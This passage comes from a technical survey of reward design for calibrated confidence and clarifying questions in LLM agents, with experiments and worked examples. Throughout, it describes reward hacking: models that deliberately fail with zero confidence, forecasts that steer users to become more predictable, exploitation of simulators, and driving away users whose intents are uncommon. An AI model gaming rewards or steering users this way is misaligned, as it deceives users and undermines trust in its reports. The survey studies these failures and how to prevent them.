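Their theorem has two parts. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the chance that the answer is right. Among answers with honest confidences, it is highest for the answer most likely to be right. The second part depends on the weight λ of success. Let S(p, 1) be the penalty for stating p and succeeding, and S(p, 0) the penalty for stating p and failing. An honest agent always gains from a better chance of success if

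S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p

For one Brier term, the left side is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so a success reward of 1 is just enough. For the log score, the left side is ln[(1 − p)/p], which grows without limit as p approaches zero. No fixed success reward is enough in that case unless the stated confidence has a minimum above zero.

To test the reward, Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The last two columns show averages over six other datasets.

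| Reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other accuracy | Other calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Success minus one Brier term (RLCR) | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Success plus log score | 59.5% | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.21 |
| Brier term only | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The last row is a pure case of deliberate failure. The model in that run already answered well before this training, during which it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

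On mathematics, RLCR reached 72.7% accuracy, against 72.9% for the success-only reward, and cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. The newer *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) also trained models on mathematics but found a less favorable result for RLCR, which scored 54.8% against 56.9% for the success-only reward. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the gap was wider, at 52.1% against 59.5%. The theorem establishes which behavior earns the most reward, but it doesn't guarantee that training produces that behavior.

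Lee and Lee recover part of the loss by having the model also state a confidence in its reasoning. They penalize that confidence when the answer is wrong, and penalize its distance from the answer confidence when the answer is right. Accuracy rose to 56.5% and 56.7% on the two models, and calibration improved. However, the added penalties are not proper. If both have a weight of 1, a model that is right half the time does best by stating 40% confidence in its answer. Lowering the stated confidence may help mainly because trained models tend to be overconfident.

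### A gamed reward in a toy task

Damani and colleagues also built a small task to provoke deliberate failure. The model sees up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and predicts the next draw. It can instead answer −1, which is never right, with a confidence of zero. After training on 10,000 examples with the log score, the model chose −1 almost every time, which gave it 0% accuracy and perfect calibration. With a Brier term instead of the log score, it made real predictions and was right 34.4% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.02.

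They found no such gaming on HotpotQA, where the log version scored only 2.6 points below RLCR. But the test was poorly suited to detecting it because every question came with both relevant paragraphs. A model that gave up only when information was missing would have had few chances to do so.

### A condition for rewards that cannot be gamed this way

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards are safe in general. Let f(c) be the total reward for succeeding with stated confidence c, and g(c) the total for failing. Honesty is optimal only if a small change in c around the true p gains nothing:

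p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p) = 0

The honest agent's expected reward is V(p) = p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p). Differentiating it gives

V′(p) = f(p) − g(p) + [p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p)] = f(p) − g(p)

because the bracket is zero. A better chance of success therefore raises the expected reward wherever success pays more than failure at the same confidence. Under a proper rule, f never falls and g never rises as confidence grows, so the hardest case is a confidence near zero. A designer only has to check that, at the lowest confidence the agent can state, success earns at least as much as failure.

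At zero confidence, success and failure both earn 0 with one Brier term, so the reward only just passes. With two terms, success earns −1 and failure earns 0. With the log score, success earns minus infinity. The table lists the main schemes that Tan and colleagues compare and the range of p in which failing outright gives a higher expected reward than trying to succeed.

| Reward | After success, f(c) | After failure, g(c) | Deliberate failure pays |
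|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 1 | 0 | Never |
| Log score only | ln c | ln(1 − c) | Unless success is certain |
| Brier term only | −(1 − c)² | −c² | Unless success is certain |
| Success plus log score | 1 + ln c | ln(1 − c) | For p below 0.65 |
| Success minus two Brier terms | 1 − 2(1 − c)² | −2c² | For p below 0.5 |
| Success minus one Brier term | 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | Never |
| Brier–log hybrid | c | c + ln(1 − c) | Never |

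They also construct rewards that penalize overconfidence and underconfidence differently. A single Brier term gives the same penalty whether the agent's stated confidence is ten points too high or ten points too low. The hybrid in the last row penalizes overconfidence more, which suits tasks where acting on a wrong interpretation has serious consequences. In most of their experiments, models trained with such rewards were less overconfident.

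### Accuracy falls most on hard questions

Tan and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for 500 steps under each scheme. One of their datasets, like the one used for RLCR, consists of HotpotQA questions with relevant sources removed at random. The others include the mathematics datasets BigMath and DeepMath. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Reward | HotpotQA, both sources | HotpotQA, one source | HotpotQA, neither source | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard |
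|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 32.3 | 41.9 |
| Success plus log score | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 27.5 | 0.0 |
| Success plus 0.19 × log score | 62.7 | 42.0 | 20.9 | 31.4 | 42.6 |
| Success minus two Brier terms | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 31.9 | 0.0 |
| Success minus one Brier term | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 31.2 | 39.8 |
| Brier–log hybrid | 61.1 | 40.0 | 19.2 | 31.7 | 29.2 |

With two Brier terms, accuracy on HotpotQA fell by 16% of its original value when the model had both sources, 45% when it had one, and 54% when it had neither. This is consistent with the arithmetic, since failing on purpose raises the expected reward only when the chance of success is low. Late in training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

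On DeepMath, the two gameable rewards drove accuracy to almost zero at every difficulty level. On BigMath, two Brier terms did almost no harm, even on hard problems that the model solved only a third of the time. One likely reason is that the model solved about two thirds of BigMath problems overall but fewer than half of DeepMath problems. When honest attempts usually earn the reward, the model may never learn a general habit of giving up.

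The results also don't explain why the log version of RLCR, at full weight, ruined accuracy in the run by Tan and colleagues even on questions with both sources, while Damani and colleagues saw only a small loss on such questions. Damani and colleagues used a larger model, but also a different starting point and different training settings, so model size alone may not explain the difference.

A reward that can't be gamed may still train poorly. The hybrid lost almost 13 points of accuracy on hard DeepMath problems, although failing on purpose never raises the expected reward under it. Its smaller slope V′(p) may explain the loss. At p = 0.4, raising the chance of success by one percentage point adds 0.010 to the expected reward when only success is rewarded, 0.008 with one Brier term and 0.005 with the hybrid. Accuracy on the hard DeepMath problems falls in the same order.

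### Rewards built from abstention thresholds

Another line of work starts from exams that penalize wrong answers. A right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. Answering has an expected value of

p − (1 − p) t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.75, for example, makes a wrong answer cost 3 points, so a student should answer only when more than 75% sure.

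Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first wrote a random threshold into each prompt and trained on this reward. The trained model refused at nearly the same rate whatever the threshold, and it refused too often even at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty.

They then had the model state a confidence c instead, and treated the answer as an abstention for every threshold above c. They rescaled the reward to 1 for a right answer, 2t − 1 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which leaves the best choice at each threshold unchanged. If every threshold is equally likely, the average reward for a right answer is

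c + ∫ from c to 1 of (2t − 1) dt = 2c − c² = 1 − (1 − c)²

and for a wrong answer it is −c². This is the RLCR reward, reached without choosing any weight between success and calibration.

Other mixtures of thresholds give other rewards. One concentrated near 0 and 1, with a cutoff ε at both ends, gives a log score. At confidence c, a right answer earns ln(c/ε) and a wrong one earns ln[(1 − c)/(1 − ε)], both divided by ln[(1 − ε)/ε]. Right and wrong answers both earn zero at the lowest confidence, c = ε, so the reward passes the same check as one Brier term.

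Tan and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Apart from constants added to the two outcomes, the rewards that satisfy their condition are exactly the mixtures of thresholds. This is because each threshold can be treated as a bet that the agent may decline. An agent that fails on purpose in effect declines every bet and gets zero. An honest agent accepts only bets with a non-negative expected value, so its expected total is at least zero.

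Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems. The uniform mixture reached 75.5% accuracy and the log version 70.1%, compared with 70.5% when only success was rewarded. Calibration error fell from 0.22 to 0.03 with the uniform mixture and to 0.08 with the log version. The log version used a different training algorithm, so the differences between the two mixtures may be partly due to the algorithm.

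Sometimes a designer wants the agent to hand back a hopeless request instead of guessing. With one Brier term, an honest attempt earns p² on average, so a fixed reward of s² for handing the request back makes that the better choice exactly when p is below s. For a threshold of 30%, the reward is 0.09. Tan and colleagues suggest instead subtracting from each outcome's reward its value at confidence s. With one Brier term, an honest attempt then earns (p − s)² on average, and deliberate failure earns s². Deliberate failure therefore earns more than an honest attempt when p is between 0 and 2s, so a designer who aimed for a threshold of 30% would get one of 60%.

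### Choosing the weights

With one Brier term, the reward for success has to be at least 1. With the log score and a 1% floor on the stated confidence, it has to be at least ln 99, or 4.6. The log weight in the experiments was small for the same reason. The lowest confidence the model could state was about 0.5%, which requires a success reward of about ln 199, or 5.3, and a log weight of 0.19 is equivalent to that reward.

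A designer should stay above these minimums. At the minimum for one Brier term, an agent with a 10% chance of success expects a reward of 0.01 from an honest attempt. If the attempt takes one more turn than giving up, and each turn reduces the reward by 0.05, giving up has the higher expected reward. The theorem assumes that honest attempts carry no extra penalty. Raising the success reward to 2 changes the expected value to p + p², or 0.11, which is more than the turn penalty. The penalty for misreporting is still (c − p)², though calibration becomes a smaller part of the total.

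### Normalization and credit

Dividing each reward by its own standard deviation can make a safe choice of weights unsafe. Suppose that in every honest conversation in a large group, the model has a 0.3 probability of success and states 30%. The success reward has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.46, while the Brier reward has a mean of −0.21 and a standard deviation of 0.18. If the model fails on purpose and states 0%, its success reward is 0.65 standard deviations below the mean, but its Brier reward is 1.15 above. The sum is positive, so training reinforces deliberate failure. Without the division, the total reward for that conversation is 0.09 below the mean.

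If all honest conversations state the same confidence, this reversal occurs at almost any p below two thirds. The designer should therefore add the success reward and the confidence score, then subtract the group mean, and not divide. Damani et al. and Tan et al. both omit the division. Separate normalization is less risky for information gains from a frozen estimator, because those gains depend on the user's replies and not on whether the final action succeeds.

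A stronger protection is to control which text each reward trains. Damani and colleagues repeated the run that had collapsed to 0% accuracy, but applied the Brier reward only to the text in which the model assessed and stated its confidence. The Brier reward could no longer train the model to give worse answers, and accuracy stayed at 62.0%, with a calibration error of 0.08. In a conversation, the designer can apply the confidence score to the stated confidence, the task reward to the actions, and the information gain to the questions. All three rewards still update the same weights, but no action is rewarded for being predictable.

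Log scores are never positive, so if a missing confidence gets zero, a model scores higher by leaving its confidence out than by stating it honestly. Tan and colleagues avoid this by giving an invalid confidence the worst possible score for that answer.

### The price of a question

Rewarding information also rewards questions that don't help with the task, such as the airline question described earlier. Suppose success earns 1 and each nat of information earns 0.1. Asking "Is it A?" raises the chance of a right booking from 0.5 to 0.8 and yields 0.69 nats, so it adds about 0.37 to the expected reward. The airline question can yield just as much information, but it adds only about 0.07. A penalty between these values, such as 0.1 per question, discourages the airline question while still leaving a net gain from asking "Is it A?"

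The penalty for asking a yes-or-no question should exceed the information weight times ln 2. For a question with n possible replies, it should exceed the weight times ln n. If the weight is too large, this bound exceeds the value of helping the user. At a weight of 0.5, the useless question would earn 0.35, more than the 0.30 that "Is it A?" adds to the chance of success. Training collapsed at this weight in the Twenty Questions experiment.

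Scoring confidence also makes questions more valuable. With one Brier term and no separate reward for information, asking "Is it A?" raises the expected reward from 0.25 to 0.68, a gain of 0.43. A designer who sets the penalty for each question based only on the 0.30 gain in success will get more questions than intended. The penalty also has to account for any bonus for asking about ambiguous requests, like the one in CIGAsk.

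### From single answers to conversations

The calculation for deliberate failure also applies at the end of a conversation. Whatever the agent has asked, it then has some probability p of succeeding, and the condition on f and g determines whether an honest attempt is worth making.

A belief over a list of intents is safer than a confidence in success. The user's intent is fixed before the agent acts, so a wrong booking doesn't make the intent easier to predict. In the three-intent example, an honest agent that books A expects 0.5 for success and −1.03 for its log score. If it fails on purpose, it loses the 0.5 and still expects −1.03. Failing on purpose therefore lowers the expected total whatever the weight on the log score, which removes the main objection to combining that score with a task reward. A separate confidence in success is still useful when bookings can fail for other reasons,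 such as a sold-out flight.

The guarantee for confidence in success does not hold when tasks give partial credit. Suppose the task score r can take any value from 0 to 1, and the reward is r − (c − r)². An honest agent states the average score it expects as c, so its expected reward is that average minus the variance of r. Failing outright still never increases the expected reward, but settling for a safe, mediocre result can. A compromise flight that always scores 0.5 has an expected reward of 0.5, while a flight that scores 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise has an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36. The agent picks the compromise, although it serves users worse on average. Raising the weight on the task score above 2.4 makes the agent pick the other flight, but no fixed weight works for every pair of options. Tan and colleagues leave partial credit to future work.

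In the experiments on RLCR, gameable rewards and thresholds, the model answered a single question and could not ask for missing information. The HotpotQA questions with missing sources are the closest to an underspecified request. Results on them suggest that a conversational agent with a gameable reward would fail most often after vague replies or once it had used up its questions. The experiments can't show whether being able to ask would reduce deliberate failure by letting the model earn a high reward honestly, or whether a penalty for asking would make giving up more attractive.

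## Keeping the agent from steering the user or the true-intent label

Under a proper scoring rule, the agent does best by reporting its uncertainty honestly, but it can also raise its score by making the user easier to predict. Suppose the agent in the three-intent example says, "Most people just take the cheapest flight. Shall I book that?" Some travelers who would have chosen the fastest flight or a refundable ticket go along with it. The share of users who choose A rises from 50% to 90%, with 6% choosing B and 4% choosing C.

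The effect on the reward depends on when the training set-up records the true intent. If it reads the intent from the user's final choice, an honest agent states (0.9, 0.06, 0.04), and its expected log score is −0.39 instead of −1.03. The leading question raises the expected score by 0.64 nats, almost as much as a neutral "Is it A?", and the agent's stated belief is accurate.

If the set-up stored each user's intent before the first question, the intents still divide 50, 30 and 20 percent among A, B and C. Steering then adds no reward, and stating (0.9, 0.06, 0.04) lowers the expected score by 0.51 nats. The replies may still carry a little information. If four in five of the users who wanted B or C answer A instead, and the rest say what they want, the leading question raises the expected score by 0.14 nats for an agent that reads the replies correctly. The neutral question raises it by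 0.69 nats, so training favors the neutral question.

Rewarding the change in score at each turn makes a late label more dangerous. The initial score normally cancels because all conversations in a group share one true intent. With a late label, the agent's questions help determine which intent the initial belief is scored against, so the agent earns the most by steering users toward the option they were least likely to want. Talking every user into C, which started at 20%, earns ln 1 − ln 0.2, or 1.61 nats. Talking everyone into A earns 0.69, and finding out what each user really wants earns 1.03 on average.

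### Forecasts that change the outcome

The classical theory excludes this problem by assumption. McCarthy's 1956 paper explicitly assumed that the forecaster could not influence the event, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025). *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens without that assumption.

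Let f(p) be the distribution of outcomes that follows when a forecaster announces p. The forecaster's best announcement maximizes the expected score S(p, f(p)). An honest announcement is a fixed point, where f(p) = p, so the forecast is still accurate after people react to it.

The two can differ even when the forecast has little influence. Suppose an agent shows the user its estimate that they will choose the cheapest flight, and every ten points added to the estimate raise the true chance by three. If the honest estimate is 70%, then

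f(p) = 0.7 + 0.3(p − 0.7)

If f(p) is the true chance after the agent announces p, the expected Brier penalty is f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p². The penalty is 0.210 if the agent announces 70%, and it reaches its minimum of 0.201 if the agent announces 85%. Announcing 85% moves the true chance to only 74.5%, so the agent overstates it by more than ten points.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule has cases like this, including cases with only one honest forecast. If the influence follows a randomly drawn smooth function, the best forecast is almost never an honest one. Under the Brier score, the error is at most the strength of the influence times the distance between the forecast and an even split. The flight example reaches this limit. In simulations with five outcomes and random linear influence, the average distance between the best forecast and the true distribution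 was 0.10.

A different scoring rule helps only when there are two outcomes. Some rules can then make the error as small as the designer likes, but the penalty for a given error has to vary exponentially across the range of probabilities, which makes them impractical. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can reduce the worst-case error below a limit that grows with the forecaster's influence. This limit applies to most lists of intents, since they have at least three entries. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also constructs rules that discourage manipulation, but only for yes-or-no predictions.

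Scoring rules also favor some honest forecasts over others. Suppose a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove accurate because of how readers respond. The expected Brier penalty is 0.09 for 10% and 90%, and 0.24 for 60%. The score therefore gives the AI a reason to avoid 60%, but no reason to prefer 10%, where the bank is probably safe, to 90%, where it probably collapses.

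### Why hiding the belief is not enough

A designer can hide the agent's stated belief from the user. The stated belief then can't influence the user directly, and for any given conversation the agent does best to state its belief honestly. But the agent still chooses the questions, and it scores better in conversations that leave the user predictable.

Boeken and colleagues find a similar limit for conditional forecasts, such as "if you take this flight, you will be satisfied with probability 0.6". Conditioning on the user's action can give the forecast a definite right answer, but classical scoring rules still fail to elicit it. Suppose a user would be satisfied with one flight 60% of the time and with another 5% of the time, and takes whichever flight has the better forecast. If the agent forecasts honestly, the user takes the first flight and the expected Brier penalty is 0.24. If the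 agent instead claims that the first flight has no chance of satisfying the user, the user takes the second, so the false forecast is never tested and the expected penalty falls to about 0.05.

One of their remedies adds a proper score to a reward for benefiting the user. If the reward is 1 when the user is satisfied, the honest forecasts have an expected total of 0.36 and the manipulative ones have a total close to 0. This is another reason to combine the belief score with a task reward, provided the task reward measures what the user wanted.

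Their other remedy scores only the gap between the forecast and the distribution it brings about. For a yes-or-no choice, the expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², where q is the forecast and p the true chance. Steering reduces the first term, but the forecast's honesty affects only the second. If a designer could rerun a simulated user's choice independently from the same point, the two outcomes y₁ and y₂ would give a product, (q − y₁)(q − y₂), that equals the second term on average.

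*Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) also removes the gain from predictability, by rewarding each of two forecasters according to how much its score exceeds the other's. An outcome that is easier to predict then helps both equally. Under all these methods, an honest agent that knows nothing scores as well as one that has learned everything, so the reward can train the agent's beliefs but not the questions it asks. To reward questions, a designer needs a label that the questions can't change.

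### Fixing the intent before the first question

In simulation, the designer can sample the intent together with the request, save it, and compute every reward from the saved copy. The reward shouldn't use the simulator's later statements, its approval of the result, or a summary of the finished conversation. Deng and colleagues rely on such a fixed intent to derive their reward. They set the probability of the goal after the question equal to its probability before the question, so only the answer can change that probability.

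Labels from old conversations need more care. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) had a language model summarize each user's goal from recorded chats with earlier assistants. The new policy can't influence those records, but the earlier assistants may have influenced them. If the designer later adds the new policy's own conversations to the data, any steering in them becomes part of the next round's true-intent labels.

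A fixed choice can also be too rigid. A traveler who wants the fastest flight may reasonably change their mind on learning that it costs three times as much, and a fixed label of "fastest" would penalize an agent for telling them. The designer can instead store a rule, such as "the fastest flight, unless it costs over $200 more than the cheapest". The right booking then depends on prices, and the agent can't change it by saying "most people take the cheapest". The rule covers only the reasons for changing one's mind that the designer thought to include.

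### Credit for the question's wording

Even with a fixed label, a question that names the right goal can earn credit before the user replies. Deng and colleagues' reward allows this because it compares the goal's likelihood after the question and answer with its likelihood before both.

Guessing a single intent doesn't raise the agent's score on average if the scorer's belief covers a fixed list of intents and started out calibrated. Suppose naming A doubles its odds in that belief, from 1:1 to 2:1. The log score rises by 0.29 nats if the user wants A and falls by 0.41 if not, for an average loss of 0.06. Naming several intents works better when the scorer measures the likelihood of a written description. "Do you want the cheapest flight, the fastest or a refundable one?" can make all three descriptions more likely and unrelated text less likely, so the question raises the score whichever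 description is true.

Li and colleagues cancel this direct effect by deleting only the reply from the comparison. *Dr. Free* (2026) applies a stricter version to models that write search questions. It holds the question and the correct answer fixed, varies only the evidence, and subtracts the answer's highest likelihood under any of several shortcut contexts. For a user's reply, the shortcut contexts would be the conversation with the question but no reply, and the conversation with neither.

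None of these subtractions removes the question's effect on the user. If a leading question gets a false "yes", the scorer still counts that "yes" as evidence. The fixed label penalizes the false answer, because a scorer that updates on the reply assigns less probability to what the user really wanted.

### Training a model to ask about the user's goal

Deng and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to decide, after a separate agent's tool calls, whether to ask the user a question and what to ask. It learned from 2,676 decision points in the retail tasks of τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark. The same model computed the likelihoods for the reward, though they note that any sufficiently capable language model could compute them.

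In preliminary runs, the policy learned to repeat vague questions, such as whether the user had any more information. The standard simulated user answered each one by revealing the next part of its hidden goal. Neither a proper score nor a frozen estimator would have caught this flaw in the simulator, because the replies did contain the goal.

For training, Deng and colleagues therefore wrote a strict simulator that gives task details only in response to specific, relevant questions. It answers vague ones with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked." They kept the standard simulator for testing. They don't report how well a policy trained with the standard simulator does, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The strict version may also discourage open questions that real people would answer usefully.

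The table gives success rates with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent on 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

| Who asks the questions | Retail | Airline | Average | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 16.5% | 14.3% | 15.4% | 0 |
| Untrained model | 16.5% | 13.3% | 14.9% | 4.2 |
| Trained on a language model's ratings of the questions | 18.3% | 8.0% | 13.2% | 2.9 |
| Trained on the goal's likelihood after the reply only | 15.6% | 10.0% | 12.8% | 2.4 |
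| Trained on the rise in the goal's likelihood | 18.3% | 17.3% | 17.8% | 1.3 |
| Nobody, but the user states everything at the start | 20.0% | 16.0% | 18.0% | 0 |

The trained model did best on average and asked far fewer questions than the untrained one. It raised average success from 23.6% to 27.3% when paired with five agents, while an untrained 8-billion-parameter questioner lowered it slightly. Training also improved two other small models by 2.4 and 3.7 points.

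Giving the agent the full goal from the start raised its success by only 2.6 points (last row of the table). Most failures therefore had other causes, and better questions could improve results on this benchmark only slightly. A difference of 1.8 points on the retail tasks is about two tasks.

The result for the likelihood after the reply is puzzling, because rewarding that level should train the policy in the same way as rewarding the rise. All the candidate questions in a group follow the same conversation, so they share the same likelihood before the question, and subtracting the group mean removes it. The five-point gap may come from how the version that rewards the level scores a decision not to ask, or from chance, so it is weak evidence that measuring a rise is better than measuring a level.

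The sample questions also don't show whether wording earns credit. Asking a customer to confirm an exchange for gray leather sneakers in size 10 earned −0.05, although the question named much of the goal. Asking for the payment method earned 0.65, but the simulated user answered by restating the whole exchange along with the gift card number, so some of that reward may be for details the question didn't ask about.

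### A reward that never uses the true intent

Kong and colleagues avoid the need for a label. Their method, InfoPO, rewards a turn when the reply changes what the agent does next:

r(t) = average over tokens of [ln π(next action | history, reply) − ln π(next action | history, placeholder)]

Here π is the policy's probability, the history includes the agent's question, and the placeholder is "No information found." The question appears in both terms, so the agent gets no direct credit for its wording.

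In theory, the expected reward equals the mutual information between the reply and the next action. Kong and colleagues prove that an agent needs a minimum amount of it to succeed. With M equally likely intents and an error rate of δ, the total must be at least

ln M − h(δ) − δ ln(M − 1)

where h(δ) is the entropy of an event with probability δ. For three intents and 90% success, the minimum is 0.70 nats. But an agent can collect this much and still fail. If it asks "Shall I book the cheapest?" and the user gives in, the "yes" makes the booking far more likely and earns a large reward, whatever the user wanted.

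The task reward has to prevent this. InfoPO adds the two signals and uses a gate to reduce the weight on information when task rewards within a group vary widely. The table gives average scores over thirteen measures from three benchmarks, including travel planning, programming with a partner and customer service.

| Version | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
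| Untrained | 0.267 | 0.326 |
| Best other training method | 0.410 | 0.416 |
| InfoPO | 0.455 | 0.481 |
| InfoPO without the gate | 0.400 | 0.425 |
| InfoPO without the task reward | 0.312 | 0.319 |

Without the task reward, the smaller model ended up slightly worse than before training.

Kong and colleagues also checked whether the agent earned its reward with vague questions. They compared targeted questions, which ask for a specific item such as an order number, with generic ones such as "Could you tell me more?"

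| Measure | InfoPO | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions among the top 10% of turns by information reward | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Generic questions among the same turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average reward, targeted questions | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Average reward, generic questions | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Targeted minus generic, at similar response lengths | 0.32 | −0.06 |
| Correlation between response length and reward | 0.16 | 0.35 |
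| Turns per conversation | 10.4 | 13.5 |

With the gate, the advantage of targeted questions is about twice as large when responses of similar length are compared, so these questions don't earn more just because they draw longer responses. Without the gate, the agent earns slightly more from generic questions and holds longer conversations. Rewarding changed actions therefore pushes the agent toward vague questions when the task reward has less control over that reward.

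However, this test can't detect steering. "Shall I book the cheapest?" is about a specific item, so it would count as targeted. A second check can't detect steering either. On the customer-service benchmark, good actions earned an average of 0.38 and meaningless ones 0.02, but "good" meant only that the action was valid and not repeated, so it could still be the wrong action for that user.

### Simulated users who agree or reveal too much

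Simulated users are easier to lead than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing the same users on 165 τ-bench tasks. The models were too cooperative, gave complete information too early and showed little real uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly instead of objecting. On an index of resemblance to human users, the best model scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

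The harm an agreeable simulator does depends on the label. If the label is a saved intent, the simulator's "yes" to a leading question carries no information, so the question earns no reward and may lead to a wrong booking. But if the agent is rewarded for the simulator's approval, the same "yes" counts as a success. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that policies can exploit this when simulators agree with their errors.

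The opposite fault is a simulator that volunteers its intent. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for tool-using agents, gives its simulator a short list of hidden details for each task. The simulator answers direct questions using only that list and declines questions about anything else. In a check of 100 conversations, 97 had no guideline violations. *MultiVerse* contrasts this with τ²-bench, whose developers found errors in 40–47% of conversations with the simulator inherited from τ-bench. In a new domain where they constrained the user's behavior, they found errors in 16%.

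Likelihood rewards add another kind of leak. If the simulator's instructions contain the sentence the scorer checks for, a reply that copies it gets a higher reward than one that gives the same information in other words. A designer can reduce this leak by giving the simulator a differently worded description or by scoring a list of labeled intents.

A policy trained against a single user simulator also learns that simulator's habits. *LOGIGEN* (2026) calls this "user-simulator hacking". Its policies were trained with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the user, and tests with GPT-4.1 in that role revealed over-optimization that did not show in the training rewards. The paper suggests using several models as users, varying their personalities and adding interruptions.

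Simulators trained on human conversations are a more thorough remedy. Suh and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter assistant against different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results. Training against a model told to play a user raised the assistant's reward, but people preferred the trained assistant to the original only 51% of the time. With a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages, the figure was 58%. Making the role-playing model larger didn't help. *MIMESIS* (2026) also trains its simulator on human conversations and adds thirteen realistic behaviors. Agents trained with this simulator outperformed those trained with GPT-5.5 when tested with nine other simulated users.

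These studies measured general quality and task success, not susceptibility to leading questions. A realistic simulator should give in to such questions about as often as people do. That makes steering more realistic, but only the fixed label removes the reward for it.

### Choosing the easy conversations

An agent can also make its remaining users more predictable by driving away some of those with less common intents. Suppose half of the travelers who want B or C give up because the agent is tedious to use for anything but cheap flights. Among those who stay, the intents divide into 67%, 20% and 13%. The expected log score of an honest belief rises from −1.03 to −0.86, even though the agent has learned nothing about any traveler's intent.

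If abandoned conversations get a score of zero, the agent can gain by driving users away, because zero is the best possible log score. In simulation, the designer can instead score the last belief in every conversation, including abandoned ones, against the saved intent. The saved intent should cover the whole request, because if the reward covers only the topics discussed, the agent can keep to topics on which users' intent is easy to infer.

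### Users whose wishes form as they talk

Real users rarely arrive with a record of their intent. A designer can ask them to write down what they want before the conversation, but this takes effort, and people who could describe their wishes fully would have little need for an agent that asks questions. Some users have no settled preference to record. A traveler who has never thought about refunds may form a view only when the agent mentions them, and the agent's wording can affect that view.

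The final choice is then often the only label available, so someone who was talked into A looks the same in the data as someone who wanted A all along. Steering can also be commercially useful. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of predictions that influence people, describes how firms whose predictions have enough influence can move whole populations toward more profitable outcomes.

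Late labels, such as a user's final choice, are safer for training an agent's beliefs than for training its questions. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a forecaster reaches honest forecasts if each update treats the current distribution of outcomes as fixed and only moves the forecast toward it. For an agent that talks to real users, this means training the estimator or the stated belief on their final choices without giving credit to the questions that came before. The agent can then learn what to ask from simulated users with saved intents.

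This removes the reward for steering but not the steering already present in the agent's questions. If the agent's usual wording leads 90% of users to choose the cheapest flight, the estimator will learn to predict 90% and will be accurate.

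## Testing a trained agent for the gaming that remains

A fixed intent, a proper score and a frozen estimator remove the main incentives to game the reward, but the policy can still exploit mistakes in the estimator and the simulator. The reward rises whether the agent exploits these mistakes or asks better questions, so the designer needs to test the trained agent on users and requests that were not in its training. Running the same tests on the model from before reinforcement learning shows which faults the training introduced.

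The tests below run roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Test | What to measure | Gaming it exposes | Worrying result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Calibration on held-out users | Stated beliefs against the true intents, turn by turn | Belief collapse | Intents given 80% are right 60% of the time |
| 2. Belief gap | The policy's log score minus the frozen estimator's on the same text | Collapse, or persuasion of the estimator | The more confident of the two scores worse |
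| 3. Second estimator | Information gain under a model from another family | Wording that suits one estimator | Gains rise only under the training estimator |
| 4. Question without its answer | Change in the estimator's log score before the user replies | Credit for wording | The average is above zero and growing |
| 5. Empty or shuffled answers | Change in entropy after a reply with no information | Confidence that grows with every turn | The belief sharpens |
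| 6. Low-confidence actions | Share of actions that are empty, invalid or plainly wrong | Deliberate failure | The share rises during training |
| 7. Equal numbers of questions | Task success after 0, 1, 2 or 3 questions | Extra questions, lucky guesses | No advantage over the earlier model |
| 8. New simulator, then people | Success and log score with different users | Habits learned from one simulator, steering | The gains disappear |

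Training usually samples several conversations from each request, and a held-out set must not contain any of those requests. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) groups its data by question because answer formats and clues about difficulty can otherwise leak into the test set.

### Why calibration error and rankings can miss collapse

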